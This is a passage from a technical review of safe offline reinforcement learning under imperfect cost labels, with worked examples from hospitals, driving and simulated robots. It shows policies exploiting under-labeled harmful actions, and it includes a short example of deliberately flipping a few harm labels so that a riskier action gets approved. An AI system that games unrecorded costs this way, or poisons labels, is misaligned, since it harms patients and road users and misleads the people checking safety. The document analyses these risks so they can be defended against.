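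Repeating the audit after each change also fails, because the policy leaves B and then returns to it. At 28% sensitivity, the matching labeled budget is 0.56%, which even A exceeds. The multiplier rises until the policy uses only A, whose harms the labels record in full. The next audit measures a sensitivity of 100%, so the budget returns to 2% and the policy goes back to B. Dividing each action's labeled rate by its own sensitivity would correct the rates, but it requires knowing the sensitivity for every kind of action.

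Logs contain many candidates for B, such as a treatment whose side effects appear after follow-up ends, or a maneuver that frightens cyclists but leaves no crash report because it doesn't touch them. Some actions directly reduce labeling. A policy that decides when to order blood tests could lower its measured rate of kidney injury by ordering fewer, and the solver would count this as an improvement in safety.

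Uneven false positives can make a policy unfair as well as overly cautious. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are in a minority dialect, 5% of posts in every group are harmful, and the true budget is also 5%, so nothing needs to be removed. If raters flag all the harmful posts and also 10% of the harmless dialect posts, the labeled rate is 14.5% for dialect posts and 5% for the rest, or 5.95% overall. If every post is worth the same reward, a policy that can distinguish posts only by dialect loses the least reward by removing dialect posts. It would remove 66 of the 100 to bring flagged posts down to 5% of the original 1,000.

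### How optimization finds the gaps

In the example with A and B, the policy finds the under-labeled action because its labeled cost is low for the reward it brings. The same thing can happen even when every label is correct, because a log is finite. Suppose a policy can choose among ten doses, each of which does harm 5% of the time, and the log contains 120 correctly labeled patients for each dose. By chance, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 2.2% on average, even though the average error across all ten doses is zero. A policy that picks the dose with the lowest measured rate appears to be well within a 3% budget but exceeds it, because that dose still does harm 5% of the time.

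More data would correct this kind of mistake. If the hospital tried the chosen dose on another thousand patients, the measured rate would move toward 5%. The estimate of B's harm would stay wrong however much data the hospital collected, because the labels would still miss three-quarters of that harm.

A learned cost estimate can also spread an error to other steps. Most methods train a network to predict the total cost still to come, and the prediction for one step is built from the prediction for the next. If the labels understate the cost by a small amount b at every step, and γ is the discount, the estimated total is too low by:

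b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.002, the shortfall is 0.2. A policy with a true cost of 0.7 could then appear to meet a budget of 0.5.

The choice of the next action adds to the problem. Gelo and colleagues train on a target of this form:

target = reward now + γ × largest value of (future value − λ × cost) over the next actions

If the labels miss an action's harm, its cost is too low, so it is more likely to have the largest value. The actions that lead to it then look better too. A driving policy could therefore learn to steer toward situations where its most dangerous option has no recorded cost.

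Keeping the policy close to the recorded behavior limits the damage. If the policy may at most double each action's share in the log, B can rise only from 10% to 20%, and true harm stays at 2%. Offline methods, including the one that Gelo and colleagues use, often stay close to the log because their estimates are unreliable away from it. Staying close can also prevent real improvements, and it offers no protection if past decision-makers already chose B most of the time.

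### Flipping labels on purpose

A simulator lets researchers corrupt the labels deliberately and measure the true cost of the resulting policy. Low and colleagues did this with TraCeS, which infers step costs from acceptable-or-not labels at checkpoints. They flipped each label with a probability of 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% and trained policies on 1,000 labeled episodes. The limit on an episode's total cost was again 25. The table gives the average true cost, with the reward in brackets:

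| Task | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 (2,522) | 15.9 (2,607) | 24.4 (2,293) | 17.2 (2,346) |
| Hopper | 18.0 (1,426) | 33.9 (1,344) | 27.3 (1,373) | 49.0 (1,310) |
| AntRun | 23.0 (494) | 21.0 (469) | 18.8 (364) | 25.8 (310) |
| CarRun | 21.4 (566) | 17.8 (544) | 11.7 (532) | 27.4 (457) |

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, exceeded the cost limit by 36% when one label in 20 was wrong, and AntRun lost 26% of its reward at 10% noise. Low and colleagues seem to understate these effects when they conclude that up to 10% noise, cost stays "near or below the unknown threshold in all tasks" and reward declines only slightly. At 20% noise, three of the four tasks were over the limit. Hopper's cost was nearly double the limit, so "close to the unknown threshold" understates that result too.

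The results also varied widely between training runs. Hopper's standard deviation was 20.6 at 5% noise and 55.2 at 20%, and its average cost was higher at 5% than at 10%, probably by chance. The table is therefore poor evidence for any precise tolerance, including the 10% that the paper suggests.

Low and colleagues say that noise should make this method more cautious, because its cost is logarithmic and the average cost rises when the predicted probabilities vary more, even if their average stays the same. For example, if noise changes two predictions of 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.81, their average is still 0.9, but the average cost rises from 0.105, which is exactly the budget, to 0.110.

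The formula for uniform errors also predicts that the policy will become more cautious. When 20% of labels are flipped, even a perfect policy gets 20% unacceptable labels, while the target allows 10%. AntRun fits this prediction up to 10% noise, since its cost and reward both fell. Hopper doesn't fit, since its cost rose while its reward barely changed. This is probably because the flipped labels also led the method to assign costs to the wrong steps, which made the policy cautious about the wrong things.

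Random flips are a fairly easy test for a method that uses many checkpoints, because when one label in the middle of an episode is wrong, the correct labels on either side help reveal it. But a reviewer who overlooks a dangerous swerve will mark every later checkpoint acceptable, and those labels will agree with each other.

### Late stops and wrong verdicts

Gelo and colleagues tested Redistribution-based Cost Inference, which spreads each episode's label over its steps, with two kinds of label error in their highway simulation. In one test, they moved the recorded stopping point of each unsafe drive by up to 15 steps in either direction. In the other, which they call "adversarial", they reversed the labels of 20% of the drives, chosen at random. They gave each safe drive relabeled "unsafe" a stopping point at a random step.

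Task reward stayed stable in both tests, and the rate of true violations changed less than with two simpler methods. One left the whole cost on the last step, and the other used a classifier to mark steps that resembled those in unsafe drives. Gelo and colleagues attribute the advantage to the smoothing that comes from spreading the cost. The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison rests on three training runs per method, and the paper shows the violation rates only in a chart.

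Both kinds of error are less harmful to the policy than the errors a real log would contain. The shifts were as likely to be early as late, so they averaged zero. Safety drivers tend to take over late, and a consistent delay would move the cost labels away from the actions that created the danger.

The random flips are also milder here because harm is common in this dataset, which came partly from an aggressive policy with frequent collisions. Suppose half of 1,000 drives are unsafe. Flipping 20% of the labels leaves 400 correct "unsafe" labels and adds 100 false ones. If only ten of the 1,000 drives are unsafe, the same flips leave eight correct labels and add 198 false ones, so 96% of the "unsafe" labels are wrong. Logs from hospitals and car companies are much more like the second case.

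Gelo and colleagues also kept the budget they had chosen with clean labels, to isolate the effect of the noise. A company with only noisy labels would have to use them to choose its budget as well. The method's guarantee doesn't help here, because it concerns step costs that add up to the verdict, and if the verdict is wrong, so is their total.

### Costs guessed from a few safe examples

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *DexDICE* where the label errors aren't random. They assume a company has ten episodes known to be safe, ten known to perform well, and a large unlabeled log. To let existing methods use such data, they trained a classifier to tell steps in the safe episodes from steps in the log, and gave a cost of 1 to any step that didn't look enough like the safe ones.

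These labels tend toward false positives because the classifier's training treats the whole log as unsafe, even though many of its steps are safe. Seo and colleagues note that such training tends to exaggerate the unsafe region, which can make a policy too conservative or lead it to accept unsafe actions. For example, a policy may overtake when it should brake if both actions have a cost of 1, because the cost no longer favors braking.

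They tested three methods on 38 simulated tasks. FISOR-IL learns which actions can still avoid harm and imitates recorded behavior within those limits. CDT is a sequence model that receives a target reward and a target cost, and TraC scores whole episodes and imitates the better ones. The table shows how many tasks each method completed within the cost limit:

| Method | With true costs | With estimated costs |
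|---|---|---|
| FISOR-IL | 35 | 4 |
| CDT | 20 | 20 |
| TraC | 30 | 29 |

(The paper's text says that FISOR-IL had true costs in the first comparison, although a table heading marks them as estimated. The size of the difference suggests that the text is right.)

With estimated labels, FISOR-IL went from the safest of the three to by far the least safe. Its average cost on the largest group of tasks was 2.25 times the limit. Label errors probably affect it most because it uses the costs to decide whether each action is allowed, whereas TraC adds them up over an episode, which lets some of the errors cancel.

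CDT's unchanged total is misleading. Of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it met the limit in six with true costs and seven with estimated costs, but only one task was in both groups. TraC stayed safe, but its average reward on those 21 tasks fell by half, from 0.38 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods also had to use estimated rewards, so the cost labels may not have caused the whole drop.

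*DexDICE* doesn't use cost labels. It imitates the high-performing episodes but gives extra weight to steps that resemble those in the safe episodes. With the same information as the other methods, it met the limit in 31 of the 38 tasks. Its safety guarantee assumes that every step in the safe examples is safe, so one unnoticed near miss among the ten episodes would violate this assumption. Seo and colleagues nevertheless report that the method tolerated moderate contamination of the safe examples.

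They also tested the policies on a real robot, one of the few experiments outside a simulator. One operator used a joystick to drive it past two obstacles to a goal 114 times, including ten aggressive drives and ten cautious ones. Each trained policy then made ten trips. FISOR-IL with estimated costs reached the goal eight times and spent 4.9% of its time too close to an obstacle. A policy that simply copied the cautious drives also reached the goal eight times and spent 3.8% of its time too close. *DexDICE* reached the goal every time and never came too close. Ten trips are too few for a precise comparison, and nobody tested FISOR-IL on the robot with correct costs, but the estimated costs didn't make FISOR-IL safe.

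### Errors that don't average out

Mathematical guarantees for safe learning often depend on the kind of error in the cost signal. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies a learner that tries actions in the world and observes a noisy cost in each state. A state is unsafe if its true cost c exceeds a threshold τ. The noise has mean zero and is independent across visits.

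The learner starts out optimistic. After n visits, it treats a state as unsafe only if:

average observed cost − √((2/n) × log(SK/δ)) > τ

Here S is the number of states, K the number of episodes and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The subtracted term allows for bad luck in the observations and shrinks with more visits. With 100 states, 10,000 episodes and a δ of 5%, the algorithm will recognize a state with a true cost of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 as unsafe after roughly 3,400 visits, when the subtracted term has fallen to 0.1. Xiong and colleagues prove that the total violation then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step shrinks toward zero.

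Now suppose the labels understate the cost of this state by 0.15 every time. The average observed cost approaches 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the learner never classifies the state as unsafe. Each visit adds another 0.1 to the true violation, and the total grows in proportion to the number of visits. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the error no longer averages zero.

Another experiment by Low and colleagues shows how directly a consistent labeling error can reach the policy. They changed the labeling rule to accept episodes with a total cost of up to 50 instead of 25. In the same four tasks, the resulting policies had average costs of 38.9, 47.9, 43.9 and 49.9. They present this as a success because every policy met the new limit. But if the real limit were 25 and the labeler mistakenly used 50, the labels would be exactly the same, so they could not reveal the error,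 and all four policies would be unsafe.

A few deliberate label errors can do more damage than many random ones. In the earlier log of 1,000 episodes, A does harm in nine of 900 and B in six of 100. If every label starts out correct, flipping 200 at random would raise the labeled harm rates to about 20.6% for A and 23.6% for B. Neither action would then meet the 2% budget, so the policy would always choose A, which is too cautious but safe. Someone who wanted B approved would need to change only five of its six harm labels to safe. B's labeled rate would fall to 1%, the policy would choose B every time, and the true harm rate would be 6%.

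Researchers could easily test for this weakness in a simulator by deleting most of the cost labels for one high-reward maneuver, leaving the rest intact, and measuring how often the trained policy uses that maneuver. Flipping 20% of all labels at random can't test for it, because that spreads the errors evenly across maneuvers.

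## How far can a small set of trusted labels go?

Adjusting a budget for label errors requires knowing the error rates. Measuring them takes a trusted sample, a set of cases drawn at random and labeled with special care, for example by having several specialists review each one. Trusted samples stay small because careful labeling takes so much work. Preventability judgments seem to need 8 to 17 reviews per case, so 500 cases would take 4,000 to 8,500 reviews.

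### Correcting a harm rate

Suppose a language model reads the records of 100,000 hospital stays and flags 6.0% of them as harmful. Careful reviewers then check 500 stays drawn at random. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Reviewers: harmful | Reviewers: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: harmful | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| Model: harmless | 3 | 466 | 469 |
| Total | 15 | 485 | 500 |

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label by subtracting the model's average error in the trusted sample from its overall rate:

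corrected rate = model's rate on all cases − (model's rate in the sample − reviewers' rate in the sample)

The model flagged 6.2% of the checked stays and the reviewers 3.0%, so the corrected rate is 6.0% − 3.2% = 2.8%. With n checked cases and N cases in total, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the model's error / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

The error is +1 for the 19 false alarms, −1 for the three misses and 0 for everything else, which gives a variance of 0.043 and a margin of about 1.8 percentage points. The second term hardly matters when N is 100,000. The method works however bad the model is, as long as the sample is random, large enough and wasn't used to train the model.

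In this example, though, the hospital would have gotten a more precise estimate without the model. The reviewers' labels alone give 3.0% with a margin of 1.5 points. Adding the model widened the margin because its labels differed from the reviewers' on 22 stays, while only 15 stays were harmful. For rare harms, the plain correction helps only if there are fewer disagreements than harmful cases, and a modest number of false alarms is enough to prevent that.

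Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the model's contribution a weight w:

rate = reviewers' rate + w × (model's rate on all cases − model's rate in the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting w = 0 ignores the model. The best weight here is about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 2.9% with a margin of 1.3 points. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using the model's labels reduces the number of trusted labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in the trusted labels that the model's labels explain. R² is 0.29 here, so about 355 checked stays would give the same precision as 500 without the model. Even so, the hospital couldn't be sure that it meets a 4% budget, because the interval runs from 1.7% to 4.2%.

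Label savings varied a lot in the original paper's tests on real data. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, the method needed 189 human labels instead of 449. In a study of income and private health insurance, it needed 5,569 instead of 6,653. Treating the predictions as correct gave an interval that missed the true value in every application. But these applications mostly concerned common things. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which studies a related method, reports "severe undercoverage" on a dataset of rare events, meaning its intervals missed the true value far too often when labels were limited.

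*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that also using the trusted sample to improve the model makes the model's errors look too small, so the interval comes out too narrow. In a simulation with 200 trusted labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 87.1% of the time when the model was trained on those same labels. Cross-fitting, which splits the sample and checks each part with a model trained on the other parts, raised this to 94.0%.

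### Checking each action separately

The corrected rate is an average over the whole log, so it can be right even if the labels miss most of the harm from one action. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) points out that a labeler's bias does little damage if it is the same everywhere. For example, a model that always rates answers one point too low is easy to correct. If the bias differs between groups of cases, the paper recommends a separate correction for each group. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) also samples each group separately and weights the results by group size.

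Take the earlier log in which action A makes up 90% of cases and does harm 1% of the time, while B does harm 6% of the time and the cheap labels miss most of it. With 500 careful reviews and no help from the cheap labels, the division between the two actions matters a great deal:

| Cases reviewed | 95% interval for B's harm rate | Margin for the log's average | Margin for a policy that picks B 80% of the time |
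|---|---|---|---|
| 450 of A, 50 of B (as in the log) | 2% to 16% | ±1.1 points | ±5.3 points |
| 250 of each | 4% to 10% | ±1.1 points | ±2.4 points |

Reviewing equal numbers from each group barely reduces precision for the log as a whole and more than halves the margin of error for the new policy. However, someone must identify B as a separate group before drawing the sample. If the labels fail only for frail patients on a high dose at night, a sample divided by dose alone may include two or three such patients. But dividing 500 reviews among 50 groups leaves ten for each, which is too few to measure a harm rate of 5%. It seems best to start with the actions that a trained policy uses much more often than past decision-makers did, because a labeling gap would do the most damage there.

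### Certifying a training set

A trusted sample can also help choose which episodes a policy should learn from. Haroon and Fleming do this in *Certified Safety Curation*, which needs no step costs at all:

1. A labeler compares 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips and says which clip in each pair is safer. A network learns to score every state so that the safer clip gets the higher total.
2. Each episode's score is the average over its states.
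3. The labeler looks at 200 episodes drawn at random from the log and says whether each one exceeded its cost budget, yes or no.
4. The method tests the 15% of episodes with the highest scores, then the top 20%, and so on down to the top 70%. It stops at the first selection that fails and keeps the last one that passed. If even the top 15% fails, it refuses to issue a certificate and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.
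5. A policy learns to imitate the selected episodes.

A selection passes if so few of its labeled episodes are unsafe that a selection over the safety limit would rarely do as well. In the main experiments, the limit is 25% unsafe episodes, and "rarely" means at most 10% of the time. About 30 of the 200 labeled episodes fall in the top 15%. Up to four of these may be unsafe, since a selection just over the limit would produce four or fewer about 10% of the time. To get a certificate, a selection therefore needs an unsafe rate among its labeled episodes of no more than about half the 25% limit.

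The method can certify a bad selection only if it passes the first bad one it reaches. The chance of that is at most 10%, however many selections it tests.

That 10% is the chance that the whole procedure ends in a false certificate, which differs from the chance that an issued certificate is false. To measure the difference, Haroon and Fleming redrew the 200 labels 2,000 times for each trained scorer. On PointGoal1, a navigation task, 65% of the draws led to a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were false. On the harder PointGoal2, only 5% of draws led to a certificate, and every one was false. Dividing 10% by the certification rate gives an upper limit on the share of certificates that are false. The limit is about 15% for PointGoal1, but it exceeds 100% for PointGoal2 and is therefore uninformative. A user with one sample has to estimate the certification rate from it, and the estimate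 tends to be too high when certificates are rare.

The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but only four of those 12 had a certificate. The method could certify eight of the nine tasks tested at a limit of 40% unsafe episodes, almost none at 10% and none at 5%. In these tasks, "unsafe" means only that an episode went over its cost budget, even by a single unit. If it meant that a patient was injured during a hospital stay, even the 25% limit would be hard to accept.

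Imitating every episode that was truly within budget also succeeded on 12 tasks, but this requires a label on every episode in the log. So 200 labels plus the clip comparisons did about as well as thousands of labels. The comparisons may not have contributed much, though, since a classifier trained on the 200 yes-or-no labels alone led to safe policies on 11 tasks. That left no labels for a certificate, but when Haroon and Fleming used 100 labels for training and 100 for testing, this version issued certificates about as often as the full method.

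### A clean training set and an unsafe policy

The certificate describes only the data, so it doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on that data will be safe. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the method issued no certificate and fell back on a cautious selection. Only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, below the 25% limit, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. A larger selection, made with the same scores, gave a policy with an average cost of about 15. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the cautious selection had removed data the policy needed. A policy that imitated only the truly safe episodes also exceeded the budget, with an average cost of about 37.

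A policy can fail like this because imitation is never exact. A small mistake takes the robot into a situation that the selected episodes don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes. The paper gives a standard bound on the damage. If ε measures the average difference between the policy's action probabilities and those in the data, the extra cost over T steps is at most:

2 × T² × (highest cost of a step) × ε

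With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and an ε of 0.001, the bound is 2,000. An episode's total cost can't exceed 1,000, so the bound is not useful.

Still, a certified selection can help other learning methods. CDT, the sequence model from the *DexDICE* comparison, went nearly 50% over budget on two navigation tasks when it trained on the full data. Retrained on certified selections for four tasks, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. But on CarRun, a task from a different simulator, CDT exceeded the budget in one of three runs even though only 5% of the selected episodes were unsafe. Simply imitating the entire log was already safe on that task, so the problem was CDT itself, and cleaner data couldn't fix it.

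The 200 yes-or-no labels and the clip comparisons both came from the benchmark's own cost function. Haroon and Fleming then added errors to the comparisons, reversing up to 30% of them in one test and introducing mistakes mainly in close comparisons in another. The selections often became less pure, most of all on Swimmer, but the rate of false certificates never rose above 10%. The theory predicts this because the guarantee depends only on the 200 yes-or-no labels, which stayed correct in every test.

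The guarantee can fail if the 200 labels contain errors. Suppose 40% of the episodes in a selection are unsafe but reviewers notice only half of them, so 20% appear unsafe. The chance of finding four or fewer episodes labeled unsafe among 30 is then about 26%, far above the promised 10%. Clinicians who review charts for preventable harm could easily miss half of it. The labeled episodes also have to be drawn at random from the log, and a hospital's existing file of reviewed cases usually isn't a random sample.

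### When the new policy acts differently

A trusted sample from the old log shows what past decision-makers did. If a new policy picks B in 80% of cases and they picked it in 10%, most of the sample concerns an action that the new policy rarely takes. Reweighting tries to correct for this by counting each case in proportion to how much more often the new policy would take the recorded action:

weight = new policy's probability of the action / past probability of the action

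Each case of A then counts 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 times and each case of B counts 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 times. Suppose a random sample of 500 has 450 cases of A and 50 of B, with the expected 4.5 and 3 harms. The weighted harm rate is (4.5 × 0.22 + 3 × 8) / 500 = 5.0%, which is correct for this policy. But one additional harm from B would raise the estimate by 1.6 points. A common formula for the effective sample size is:

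(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here, after reweighting, the 500 careful labels are about as informative as 78 labels on the new policy's own decisions.

Long episodes make this much worse, because the weights for the steps multiply. If the new policy is just 10% more likely than the doctors were to take each recorded action, a hospital stay with 60 steps gets a weight of 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300. A few such stays can determine the whole estimate. Reweighting also can't evaluate an action that never appears in the log.

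Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show how to combine reweighting with their correction for less trusted labels. In a test on census data, they strongly overrepresented women in the large unlabeled group, and the reweighted interval still contained the true relationship between age and income. They knew the weights because they had created the imbalance. A hospital would have to estimate how likely its doctors were to choose each dose, and the weights will be wrong if the doctors relied on something that isn't in the record.

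Running the new policy on a limited number of cases and labeling those is more dependable. With 500 fresh cases and a harm rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with more than 5 for the reweighted sample. The cheap labels can help again if someone measures their errors on the new cases.

Collecting fresh labels raises an ethical problem that reviewing old charts doesn't. If the policy's harm rate is 5%, about 25 of those 500 patients would be harmed, compared with seven or eight under the old mix of A and B. Starting with 50 patients limits the harm, but that is too few to distinguish a 5% rate from a 2% rate, since the expected numbers of harms are 2.5 and 1. The rollout also has to last long enough for slow harms to appear. If the developers retrain the policy on the fresh labels, they need another set to check the result.

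None of this is a problem in a simulator, where Haroon and Fleming ran each finished policy for 2,000 new episodes. On ten of the 15 tasks, they could show with 90% confidence that the average cost was within budget for all five training runs. This wasn't possible with 100 episodes, because a single episode could in principle have a cost of 1,000. The new episodes also revealed differences between runs that weren't visible in the training data. On one task with a budget of 25, three runs produced policies with average costs of 4.7 to 7.3, while the other two produced policies with average costs of 27.6 and 59.1. The size and purity of the selections each explained only about a tenth of such variation, so nobody could have reliably picked out the bad runs in advance.

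### Logs with almost no harm

Careful organizations have a further problem, because a log with very few harms offers almost nothing to check the labels against. If reviewers find no harm in n random cases, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Even if none of 300 cases involves harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no harm.

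Reviewing the cases that a model has flagged finds more harms per hour, but it doesn't show how many the model missed. Suppose a model flags 500 of 100,000 drives, and reviewers confirm danger in 100 of them. They also check 300 of the unflagged drives and find no danger. The other unflagged drives could still include almost 1,000 dangerous ones. The model could therefore have caught anywhere from 9% to 100% of the dangerous drives, and these could make up anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1% of all drives.

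Such logs are also a problem for a learner, because a cost of 0 at every recorded step gives it no signal about what to avoid. At some of those steps it may already be too late to prevent a collision, as when a car is doing 20 m/s with a wall 5 m ahead. Logs in which a person always steps in just before a collision contain many such steps, all labeled safe.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, try to create the missing examples with a method called PROCO:

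1. A language model receives a description of the recorded variables and of the safety rule. It writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule.
2. The researchers test this function on up to 100 known unsafe samples, all of which it should flag. They also check that it flags an acceptable share of the safe log. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
3. A group of networks learns from the log to predict what happens after each action.
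4. Starting from recorded situations, these networks simulate short futures with some random variation in the actions. PROCO keeps the futures in which the cost function reports a violation.
5. An existing offline method uses the simulated violations to learn which situations lead to harm, and then trains its policy.

The strict cost function matters because prediction errors grow with every simulated step. If the function counts being within 1 m of the wall as a violation, the simulation reaches a violation in fewer steps, with less accumulated error.

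Xue and colleagues removed all the unsafe data from 17 simulated tasks, apart from 100 samples per task for checking the cost function. They then trained three existing methods with and without PROCO. FISOR is related to the FISOR-IL method that failed with estimated costs in the *DexDICE* experiments. Rewards are on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest in the log:

| Method | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward without | Average reward with |
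|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The large gain in safety came with a large loss of reward. With FISOR, the average reward fell by 72% and was close to zero on several tasks, which suggests that the robot often stayed safe by hardly attempting the task. The test for safety was also looser than the stated aim of zero violations, since a policy counted as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode.

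Tests that removed parts of the method suggest that most of it is necessary. Safety dropped significantly without the simulated futures and was also poor without the instruction to be strict or without the checks on the cost function. On navigation tasks, where the networks predicted less accurately, longer simulated futures made the policies less safe.

The method needs a safety rule that someone can state and a program can compute from the recorded variables. That works for a speed limit or the distance to an obstacle. It would work much less well for lost fingertips if the record has no variable for blood flow to the hands. The networks also have to predict what happens in situations that were avoided while the log was collected. For example, a log of patients who never had kidney failure contains little information about how kidneys fail.

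Even a perfect score on the 100 unsafe samples has limited value as a check. If the samples are a random draw from all the harms that could occur, the function may still miss about 3% of those harms, by the same 3/n rule. In a real log with few violations, the samples are more likely to be the harms that somebody happened to notice.
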